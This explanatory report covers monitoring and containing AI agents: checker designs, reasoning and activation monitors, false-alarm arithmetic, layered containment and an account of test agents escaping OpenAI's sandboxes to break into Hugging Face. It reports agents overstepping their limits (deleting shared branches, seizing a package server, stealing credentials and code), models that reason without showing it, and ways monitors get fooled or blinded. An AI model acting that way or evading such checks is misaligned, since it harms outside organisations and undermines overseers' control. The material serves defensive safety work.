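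Credential monitoring records each use of a password or access key. It can reveal that a key issued for reading one database was used at another service. It works badly when many agents share a key. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server, so records of its use could not by themselves identify the agent responsible. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. Anthropic gives Cowork's virtual machine a limited credential for each session, which it can revoke without affecting the user's own credential.

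Harm done by permitted means is hard to detect in these records. If a planted instruction leads an agent to send files through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. For this reason, Anthropic prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the agent reads it, even though this adds delay and sometimes fails.

### Tool calls

A tool call is a command or request that an agent sends to one of its tools. A monitor that receives both the full call and the user's request can compare them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI system reviews another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary network and security monitoring.

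Anthropic built a monitor like this for Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an AI checker replaces most permission prompts and can block a command before it runs. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's own records of actions the checker should stop. One agent was asked to "clean up old branches" and began deleting them from the shared repository, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another agent was told to cancel a job, found one with a similar name, and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was.

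The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. In tests on real cases, the checker also did better with both removed. But it can no longer tell where a detail came from. If a command includes the job ID abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the ID up or invented it.

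A monitor can also miss unauthorised actions when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent's monitor receives the first agent's instruction where the user's request would normally be, so any action that follows it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the checker at the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with the user's request.

Even a complete record of calls may not reveal harm in the work itself. For example, a subtle security hole in a 300-line repair would appear in the record as an ordinary file edit, and finding it takes the same skill as any other code review.

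### Written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can reveal the purpose of a command, often before the agent has run it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why that text should contain useful evidence. Nearly all advanced models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed series of layers. When reasoning takes more steps than the layers can handle, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, using the text as working memory. If a harmful plan needs long, careful reasoning, some of that reasoning should therefore appear in the text.

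Experiments support part of this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor, based on 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. OpenAI had no reasoning monitor running on the evaluation involved in the July 2026 incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate already knowing what had happened, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it, which nobody did after the alert on 27 June.

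The working-memory argument does not cover short tasks, such as deleting the wrong folder, that don't need a long chain of thought. The argument also gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK institute found a broader decline. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they conclude that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

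### Internal activity

If a model writes less down, a monitor can try to read its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating these numbers, which mean nothing to a human reader, into English.

The method starts with two copies of the model. One learns to turn a list of activations, *h*, into a short description, *z*. The other learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance

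‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

as small as possible, where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt list. A description that omits something important makes the rebuilt list less accurate, so the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but had not written so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

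The training score rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require a description to be true. A translator can therefore add an invented detail as long as the rest of the description lets the second copy rebuild accurately. For this reason, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores invented content separately from usefulness. The translator is also a language model, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found explanations that drew on the translator's processing instead of the monitored model's, so a security team needs another way to check an alarming description.

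According to Lindsey in December 2026, Anthropic nevertheless runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

James Mickens, one of Guillotine's designers, doubts that any monitor of this kind can be the main defence. A language model computes with numbers, and words are only its input and output. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that a monitor relying on the model's language, whether written or extracted from its activations, can therefore never be completely sound. He recommends taint tracking, in which the computer labels all data the model produces and follows the labels as the data moves. If labelled data is about to change something the model should never influence, such as the monitor's own settings, the system can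 block the change without interpreting what the model meant. Taint tracking resembles the enforceable rules that Schneider described and has the same limit, because somebody must list the protected items in advance.

### Before, during and after an action

A check that runs before an action makes the agent wait, so it must be fast, and it can't use evidence from the agent's later actions. A reviewer who reads the logs afterwards can take hours to examine the whole run, but may be too late to prevent the harm.

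It is sensible to check an action before it runs if it can't be undone, and to review it afterwards if it can. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because the user can review and undo them through the project's history. Commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the checker first. Similarly, a bad edit by the agent that repairs bugs can wait for the person who reviews the finished change, but an action that might send a password outside the company should be checked first, because the password can't be recalled.

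Live monitoring falls between the two. The agent keeps working while a monitor watches and can stop the run, so its value depends on whether the monitor detects a problem before the harm happens. The UK institute adopted it after an incident of its own in 2026, when agents in a hacking evaluation acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists live monitoring among the changes the institute made before resuming most of its evaluations.

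Tripwires can work at any of these points and need very little judgement, because normal work should never set them off. After the February 2026 exercise in which a researcher got Claude Code to send out credentials, Anthropic's staff discussed the researcher's instructions in their internal chat. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the staff added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would show up if an agent picked up the instructions. A well-placed tripwire causes few false alarms, but an agent that never touches it can do harm without setting it off.

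### People who approve commands

The best-known blocking check is a person who clicks "allow" or "deny". In Claude Code, the share of requests that users accept had risen from 93% to 97% by August 2026, though neither figure measures how many they should have refused. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not approve everything out of habit. They may reject plans more often than commands because plans are easier to judge, or because plans are more often a matter of taste.

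To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not what the study was measuring. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

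Testers showed fatigue within the sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate did not change. People guarding their own company's database would probably take more care than hired testers in an artificial project, so the 13.6% may be too low for them. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline, because the testers worked under the same conditions throughout.

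The checker missed 116 commands, and testers caught just six of those. We can roughly estimate from this that using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Testers therefore seem to have missed these commands even more often than they missed the rest.

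Data from real use supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

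### What the 83% measures

Anthropic's figure of about 83% for the automatic checker comes from only 52 actions, of which the checker missed about nine. All were real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and either an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 70% to 91%. The sample also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

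In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

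The checker's miss rate varies widely with the test. It missed 12% of the artificial examples that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used to attack it, and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Auto mode did much worse in an outside test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, letting through 115 of the 142 actions that the testers classed as harmful. The test used 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs, and the requests varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do.

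| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of agents going too far | 83% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | 94% |
| 1,053 planted commands in the study with paid testers | 89% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 93% |
| 142 harmful actions in the outside test | 19% |

The tests used different versions of the checker. In the outside test, a Claude model did the first round of labelling and people verified its labels. Some of the harmful actions in that test never reached the checker, because auto mode allows certain kinds automatically. The checker still missed 70% of those that did reach it. The scenarios concentrated on vague requests, where Anthropic had also found its checker weakest. An obvious theft of data is much easier to classify than a clean-up that goes slightly too far.

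A company can therefore learn little about its own agents from a single recall figure unless the test resembles the work those agents do. It can get a more relevant figure by planting harmful events in its own system and counting how many its monitor flags.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

When harmful actions are rare, even a monitor with good recall can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and its monitor has 83% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Each day, the monitor flags on average 8.3 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

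In general, if a fraction *p* of actions is harmful, the monitor's recall is *r* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Here p is 0.00001, so the formula gives 0.8%. Perfect recall would raise this only to about 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about eight in a million, 120 times lower. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems, because break-ins make up so little of a computer's activity.

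A score that combines missed cases and false alarms can hide a high false-alarm rate. *Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's tests of written reasoning, multiplies a monitor's recall by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.25. The monitor in the example scores 0.83 × 0.999, or about 0.83. Another monitor with 92% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate gets about the same score, but would produce 100,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The score is useful for OpenAI's purpose, comparing how readable different models' reasoning is, but not for estimating how many reviewers a monitor needs.

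Reviewing the example's 1,008 daily alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours, the work of ten or eleven people. These reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless actions, much like the users who approve 97% of prompts. If they did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, they would recognise about one of the eight real alarms. Trained reviewers should do better, but every real alarm they miss lowers the whole system's recall below the monitor's.

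### Reviewing in stages

One remedy is to run a check that takes little compute on everything, and a more careful one only on what the first flags. In Anthropic's checker, a fast filter instructed to lean towards blocking gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real commands and other tool calls from Anthropic's employees, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% for the filter alone and 0.4% for the full process. Of the 52 real cases that should have been flagged, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

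The table applies these rates to a million actions, ten of them harmful. The last row shows the monitor from the earlier example with a second stage added, assuming that stage sorts alarms as well as Anthropic's does.

| Monitor | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Single check from the example | 8.3 | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 85,000 |
| Anthropic's filter and second stage | 8.3 | 4,000 |
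| Single check plus a second look | 7.4 | 47 |

In the last row, one person could read all the alarms in about four and a half hours, but the monitoring would miss nearly one more action a day. The assumption behind that row is also optimistic. Anthropic's second stage receives many easy cases from a filter that flags actions very readily, while a more selective first check would pass on mainly the harmless actions that look most harmful.

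The recall of a two-stage process is the recall of the first stage multiplied by the share of real alarms that the second stage keeps. The second stage can't recover an action that the first stage let through, so it makes sense to set the first stage to flag too many actions and leave the second to separate real alarms from false ones.

Anthropic can tolerate 4,000 false alarms per million actions because people don't read most of them. The checker refuses the command and gives a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session, and if nobody is present the run ends. If false refusals occurred at random, the chance of three given consecutive actions all being wrongly refused would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. The real chance is higher because an agent often retries something similar after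 a refusal. The limit of twenty is easier to reach by accident, since a very long session with 5,000 checked actions would average twenty false refusals.

Ranking the alarms also helps when people do have to read them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude assess each conversation immediately after it responds, including how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier on misuse by users. A model's self-assessment would be much weaker evidence if the model itself were misbehaving.

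In the example with a single check, 1.7 harmful actions a day still go unflagged. A reviewer who checked 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions every day would find a harmful one about every year and a half. A monitor that uses different evidence has a better chance, because an action that looks ordinary as a command may still leave an unusual trace in network traffic or credential use.

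## How do a box and a monitor work together?

Protocols combine a box with a monitor because every monitor misses some harmful actions and a box must leave some openings to be useful. The box limits how much damage an agent can do and how fast. This gives the monitor time to raise an alarm, and a person or a program then stops the agent.

Suppose a planted instruction makes the bug-repairing agent copy the company's private code to an outside server. Over a fast connection, it could send everything within minutes, before anyone had read an alert. If the box allows only a slow connection, the same theft takes hours. The slow connection can't identify the theft, but it may give someone enough time to read the monitor's alert and stop the copying before most of the code is gone.

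### The race between alarm and harm

The arrangement works only if

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time to harm,

where the detection time and the time to harm both start when the agent begins its harmful course of action. Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, introduced this idea in 1999 as "time-based security" and illustrates it with a jewellery shop. The alarm reports a break-in after one second, and the police take about two minutes to arrive. If the window offers no resistance, the robbers have 121 seconds. Glass that holds for longer than that defeats them, but glass that holds for 60 seconds still leaves them a minute inside.

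Suppose the coding agent can read 10 gigabytes of private code and its box lets out at most 10 megabytes a minute. Sending everything would take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. If the monitor raises an alarm after five minutes, a responder decides within 30 minutes, and shutdown takes one more, the agent will have sent at most 360 megabytes, less than 4% of the code. But it could send a password within the first second. Delay only helps against harm that takes time, so for faster harm the box has to make the action impossible or a check has to come before it.

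The 30 minutes comes from a rule at OpenAI. Since the July 2026 incident, the company has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default when nobody is sure is therefore to pause. A fast agent could still keep working for half an hour before that happens, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

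Delay helps responders only if it comes after the first alarm. If an agent spends three days getting through an inner wall and the only sensor is on the outer one, those three days give responders no extra time to act. Sensors therefore belong at the first barrier the agent reaches, with the strongest remaining barriers after it.

The condition also has to hold at the time of the week when the response is slowest. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes how a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014 and told ground control about it. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. The co-pilot's report made the hijacking easy to detect, but the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. A security team that answers every alarm in ten minutes, but only during a 40-hour working week, covers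 24% of the hours in which an agent can run.

Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real timings in a public database of security breaches. In the 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact discovery time, discovery took 198 days on average, and victims found only 23% of the breaches within 20 days. Only five records gave an exact time for the theft of data. Four of those also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four the thieves finished before the breach was discovered. In one case, the theft took two days and discovery took 15. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, attacks that defenders stopped in time would seldom appear in a database of breaches, and the intruders were human rather than AI systems. Still, these victims would have needed to detect the breach days or weeks sooner before a faster shutdown could have helped.

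An alarm that comes after the harm can't prevent it. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful events but a third of those alarms come too late, it can prevent only 60% of the events.

### The chance that both fail

Suppose the box fails to stop 1 in 100 harmful attempts, and the monitor misses 1 in 10, counting late alarms as misses. If the two failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the other, the chance that both happen is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

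Now suppose that some of the events that defeat the box also blind the monitor. Let *q* be the chance that the box fails, *m* the monitor's ordinary miss rate, and *c* the share of box failures that also blind the monitor. The chance that both fail is

q × (c + (1 − c)m).

With *c* at 10%, this is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0019.

| Box failures that also blind the monitor | Chance that both fail |
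|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| All | 1.00% |

In the last row, the monitor adds no protection. The formula also helps a team decide whether to improve the monitor or reduce the overlap. When half of all box failures blind the monitor, even a monitor that otherwise never misses would leave a 0.5% chance of joint failure. Keeping the existing monitor and halving the overlap would reduce that chance to 0.33%. At 10% overlap, perfecting the monitor or eliminating the overlap would each reduce it to 0.1%.

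Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem in industrial equipment. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several parts at once. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, presents the beta-factor model as the most widely used way to account for it. The model splits a part's failure rate λ into an independent rate, λ_I, and a common-cause rate, λ_c. The beta factor is

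β = λ_c / λ,

the fraction of the part's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that every failure affects either one part alone or all of them together.

If two identical parts each fail with probability Q, the chance that both fail is roughly

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q at 1% and β at 5%, the formula gives 0.059%, about six times the 0.01% expected if the parts failed independently. Adding a third identical part lowers this only to 0.050%, and further copies make almost no difference, because the shared cause makes them all fail. The formula does not fit the box and the monitor exactly, since they are different kinds of parts with different failure rates, but *c* plays the same role for them as β does here.

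Engineers estimate β from expert judgement, checklists or past failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, uses a checklist of about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training. It gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a shutdown. There is no good reason to use those values for AI systems. Common-cause failures are rare, which makes β hard to measure even for ordinary machinery. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) found too little data to estimate it for software in industrial control systems. Unlike a mechanical part, an agent may also search for weaknesses, and one that defeats both the box and the monitor is especially useful to it. The 10% and 50% in the example illustrate how much the answer depends on the overlap and are not estimates of it.

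### What the box and the monitor may share

Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a part failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to several parts. If damp air ruins the gas detectors in a factory, the damp is the root cause, and the room they share is the coupling factor. The detectors may fail weeks apart, so the first failure can look like an isolated fault.

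Removing either element helps, but coupling factors are often easier to find because they are similarities, such as shared software, staff, procedures or location. Zio (2025) warns in lecture slides that ignoring dependent failures leads to a gross underestimate of risk. One of Zio's examples is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged cables belonging to several safety systems at once. The table shows the same search for similarities applied to an AI agent.

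| What they share | Effect on the box | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One credential for many agents | Any agent can reach everything the credential opens | Records of its use do not identify the agent |
| One supporting service, such as a package server | A flaw in the service can open a way out | Harmful traffic mixes with normal traffic to the service |
| Logs that the agent can alter | Engineers cannot find the hole they need to close | Reviewers read a false account |
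| One computer or kernel | One flaw can let the agent out | The same flaw can let the agent switch the monitor off |
| One administrator or settings file | One mistaken change can open the network | The same change can turn off the alerts |

OpenAI's research network had a shared credential and a shared package server in the months before the July 2026 incident. OpenAI concluded that preventing, detecting and limiting an attack each require several independent controls.

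Two checks can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because some cases are hard for both. Anthropic's paid testers did especially badly on the dangerous commands that its automatic checker had missed, perhaps because both judged commands by their text. This is another reason to give a monitor different evidence, such as network traffic.

### Where Lu puts each part

One way to separate the parts is to put them in different places. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, published in November by a researcher at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, sets out five design patterns for testing AI systems safely. Three of them concern how the box and the monitor fit together. (The other two deal with verifying the controls and with shutting down everything an agent has started.)

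**Nested containment** puts the sandbox inside a second barrier, the outer boundary, which has its own enforcement. The outer boundary has to protect the real world when evaluators deliberately relax the sandbox's controls or test whether an agent can break out of it.

| Part | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, with their tools and data | Inside the sandbox | They can work without being able to change the safety controls |
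| A simulated outside system | It can sit between the two boundaries | Evaluators can observe what an agent does to a system it finds after leaving the sandbox |
| Supervisors and fixed rules | Between the boundaries | They can stop an action on its way out, and the agents cannot alter them |
| Monitor and stored evidence | Between the boundaries | The agents cannot edit the record |
| Real systems | Beyond the outer boundary | They stay protected if the sandbox fails |

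The sandbox also holds any agents that help run the test, for instance by preparing tasks or reviewing results. Lu does not treat them as more trustworthy than the agents under test, because either kind may behave unsafely.

If an agent crosses the inner boundary, the run may continue as long as the evaluators can still observe the agent and it stays within agreed limits. The run must stop if the agent threatens the outer boundary or reaches a test limit, or if the evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. Continuing the run gives evaluators evidence about what an agent does after a partial escape, but leaves them with one fewer barrier.

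The space between the boundaries is also a weak point because it holds the supervisors, the monitor and the evidence, and possibly the simulated system that an escaping agent is supposed to find. Unless further walls separate them, an agent that gets into this space could reach everything that could be used to detect it. Lu requires that agents be unable to change the outer controls or the evidence, but a team would have to build and test the separation needed to ensure this.

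**Diverse supervisors** assess an agent's proposed action before it goes ahead. They may be people, AI systems or both, and may look for different dangers or examine the same danger in different ways. For example, one might check whether a command could leak data, while another checks whether it could damage a system that other people use. Each receives the agent's task, its permissions and its actions so far. They can judge the action separately before comparing their judgements, so that one supervisor's mistake doesn't influence the rest. Fixed rules then enforce the outcome, including any requirement for human approval. These rules can restrain a very capable agent because checking a specific condition, such as whether a connection goes to the public internet, is often easier than doing the agent's task.

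The beta-factor formula shows why the supervisors need to differ. Two supervisors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would both miss the same action 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If half of each supervisor's misses came from a shared weakness, that figure would rise to about 5%. Two copies of one AI model with the same instructions could do even worse. Extra supervisors also take time, computing power and human effort, so Lu recommends deciding beforehand which actions need more than one.

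**Silent monitoring** sends records of the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity out through a one-way channel. The findings go to human evaluators or authorised controls but never to the agent, because it could learn from them what the evaluators are looking for and change its behaviour. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, gives the agent a reason for each refusal. This helps a customer who wants the work finished, but it would spoil a test of how the agent behaves when it believes nobody has noticed what it did.

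It is hard for a monitor to stay silent while also blocking actions, because the agent can notice when an action is blocked. Lu's design reduces this conflict by leaving blocking to supervisors and fixed rules, while the monitor only collects evidence and reports. A one-way channel stops the monitor from influencing the agent, but the agent can still influence an AI monitor, because the monitor has to read the agent's text, which could contain instructions aimed at it.

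Lu's paper proposes a design but does not measure how much each pattern reduces risk. Its strength is that the positions follow from the simple requirement that no agent should control the thing that checks it.

### When a stronger box weakens the monitor

Containment can interfere with monitoring, as it does in Claude Cowork. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine containing the agent also shuts out the customer's security software, which is a serious problem for companies that must show auditors what happens on their machines.

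Anthropic's present remedy is to collect event logs afterwards, so detection takes at least as long as the wait for the next collection. If administrators fetch the logs once a day, a harmful action could go unnoticed for 24 hours, and the protocol works only against harm that takes longer than that.

A monitor inside the virtual machine could keep a detailed and immediate record, but an agent that took control of the machine's kernel could switch the monitor off. A monitor outside the machine would keep running, but it would have less information. For example, it could measure the traffic leaving the machine without showing which program sent it or why. Using both is sensible because the outer monitor can report if the inner one suddenly stops sending data.

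Sometimes it is better to give up some isolation. Anthropic moved local connectors out of the virtual machine partly because they were harder to audit inside it. Companies can now inspect them like any other installed program.

A strong box can also weaken monitoring by making it seem unnecessary. Anthropic's engineers write that a tight perimeter lets a team relax its oversight, and the company supplies a container in which Claude Code can run without anyone approving individual actions. Whether this is wise depends on how many harmful actions the supervision caught. In the example with a box that fails once in 100 attempts, dropping a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions raises the chance that one succeeds from 0.1% to 1%. To make up for that, the box would have to fail only once in 1,000 attempts. Dropping a person who catches 14%, about the same share as Anthropic's paid testers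 caught, raises the chance only from 0.86% to 1%. In both cases, the box becomes the only thing preventing harm, so its faults matter more.

The political scientist Scott Sagan described a similar effect among guards at secure sites. Adding guards can reduce security if one error affects them all, if each relies on the others to do the work, or if managers feel safe enough to take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, applies the third to AI, warning that an elaborate containment system may encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments. AI developers have a clear incentive to do so, since they usually build a better box in order to put a more capable agent in it.

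### Four levels, as in a nuclear plant

Turchin collects more than 50 ideas for containing an AI and arranges them in four levels, modelled on the defences of a nuclear power station.

| Level | Nuclear plant | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe design | Fuel and reactor physics that limit the chain reaction | Goals and structure that make failures mild |
| 2. Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency rods | Limits on self-improvement, and automatic stops if the AI turns against its owners |
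| 3. Barriers | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from the internet and other systems |
| 4. Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that has already escaped |

The box comes third in this scheme, after the monitor. Turchin thinks that if a developer needs the box, the project has probably failed already, and he gives boxing about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI, though he doesn't derive that figure. Anthropic's engineers recommend designing containment first because they want to limit the damage today's agents can do. Turchin is worried about an AI that improves itself until no box can contain it, so he wants to stop the improvement before it gets going.

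His second level depends on catching the moment when an AI decides to work against its owners. He argues that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so that decision should be briefly readable. He accepts that it might be readable for only a millisecond, which is too short for a person to be involved in the response. He also pointed out in 2021 that the neural networks of the time produced no readable stream of thought. Many models now write out their reasoning, which makes the idea more practical, but they are also getting better at solving problems without writing it out.

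The fourth level is much weaker than its nuclear counterpart. It includes data that would shut down an escaped AI that read it, and a second AI whose only goal is to stop the first. Turchin doubts that the second AI would catch up. He also notes that radioactive contamination fades with time and distance, whereas an escaped AI could gain resources.

The argument for using many layers is that the failure rates of independent layers multiply. If four independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all four will fail in about one of every 10,000 attempts. Weak measures also help when there are many of them. If 30 independent measures each fail 90% of the time, they will all fail in about 4% of attempts (0.9³⁰).

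Turchin acknowledges the main objection, that a sufficiently capable agent may get through every stage. Its capability would then be a common cause of failure across the layers. If there is just a 1% chance that the AI in the box can defeat all four layers, the total chance of failure rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and the quality of the individual layers hardly affects the result. The nuclear comparison gives no guidance here, because a chain reaction follows the same physics whatever the operators build around it. Some of the measures also interfere with one another. Turchin suggests encrypting parts of an AI's program so that it cannot study itself, but notes that this is the opposite of making an AI transparent.

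The history of nuclear power supports using layered defences in general, but it also shows how they can fail. Turchin notes that Chernobyl lacked several standard defences, and that its emergency rods briefly strengthened the reaction they were supposed to stop. At Fukushima, the meltdown also affected the pools of spent fuel because they were inside the reactor building, which makes location the coupling factor, in Rausand's terms.

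Turchin expects any containment to fail eventually, so he recommends using the most powerful AI as seldom as possible. He counts use in "ticks", such as one answer from a system that only answers questions. If each tick has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 ticks safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 is about 37%. He suggests using the few ticks for work that reduces the need for more, such as having the system write a narrower program that searches for new drugs. Somebody would have to check that program very carefully, since it leaves the box by a permitted route.

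This advice suits a laboratory with a handful of important questions, but not a company whose agents take a million actions a day. To have a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for one day, the company would need a risk below about one in ten million per action. To have the same chance over a year, it would need a risk below about one in 3.5 billion.

For regular use, Turchin instead proposes a "safe operation level", at which an AI is useful but still predictable. He sets this at roughly the ability of ten people working together, because a manager in a small organisation typically supervises about that many, and considers anything above the level of 1,000 people unsafe. He calls the ten-person figure an intuitive bet. It is hard to apply to current models, which outperform large teams at some tasks and make elementary mistakes at others.

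Turchin's claim that containment must eventually fail is correct if the risk per use never falls below some fixed level above zero, because a failure then becomes almost certain after enough uses. But engineers can lower the risk by repairing the box. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all future years would stay below 2%. Turchin credits the safety of nuclear power and aviation to what those industries learned from many small accidents. For AI containment to improve in the same way, its early failures have to be small enough to survive and visible enough to study, and repairs have to keep pace with increasingly capable agents.

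## What happens when containment fails in practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in their own tests had acted against real organisations. These incidents all happened during evaluations of hacking skills, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

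The OpenAI case has the fullest public record. The company's own report is 37 pages long, and an outside analysis published the same day is 91 pages (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

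### From the first warning to the link with Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret that proves the attack worked. Every agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could install software from the same package server. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

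The trouble began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training models. The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date | What happened to the barriers | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training got onto the internet against the rules, some of them through the package server | An internal team noticed disallowed access, but the activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A day after agents took administrator control of the package server, a security tool raised an alert | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
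| 5 July | The agents' heavy traffic had crashed the server, and responders found the takeover | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a clean replacement |
| 7 July | The replacement blocked the known route out | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8–10 July | Agents got out through a different flaw and found working Hugging Face credentials online | OpenAI did not intervene |
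| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials among the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI made the link, told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

During the intrusion, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

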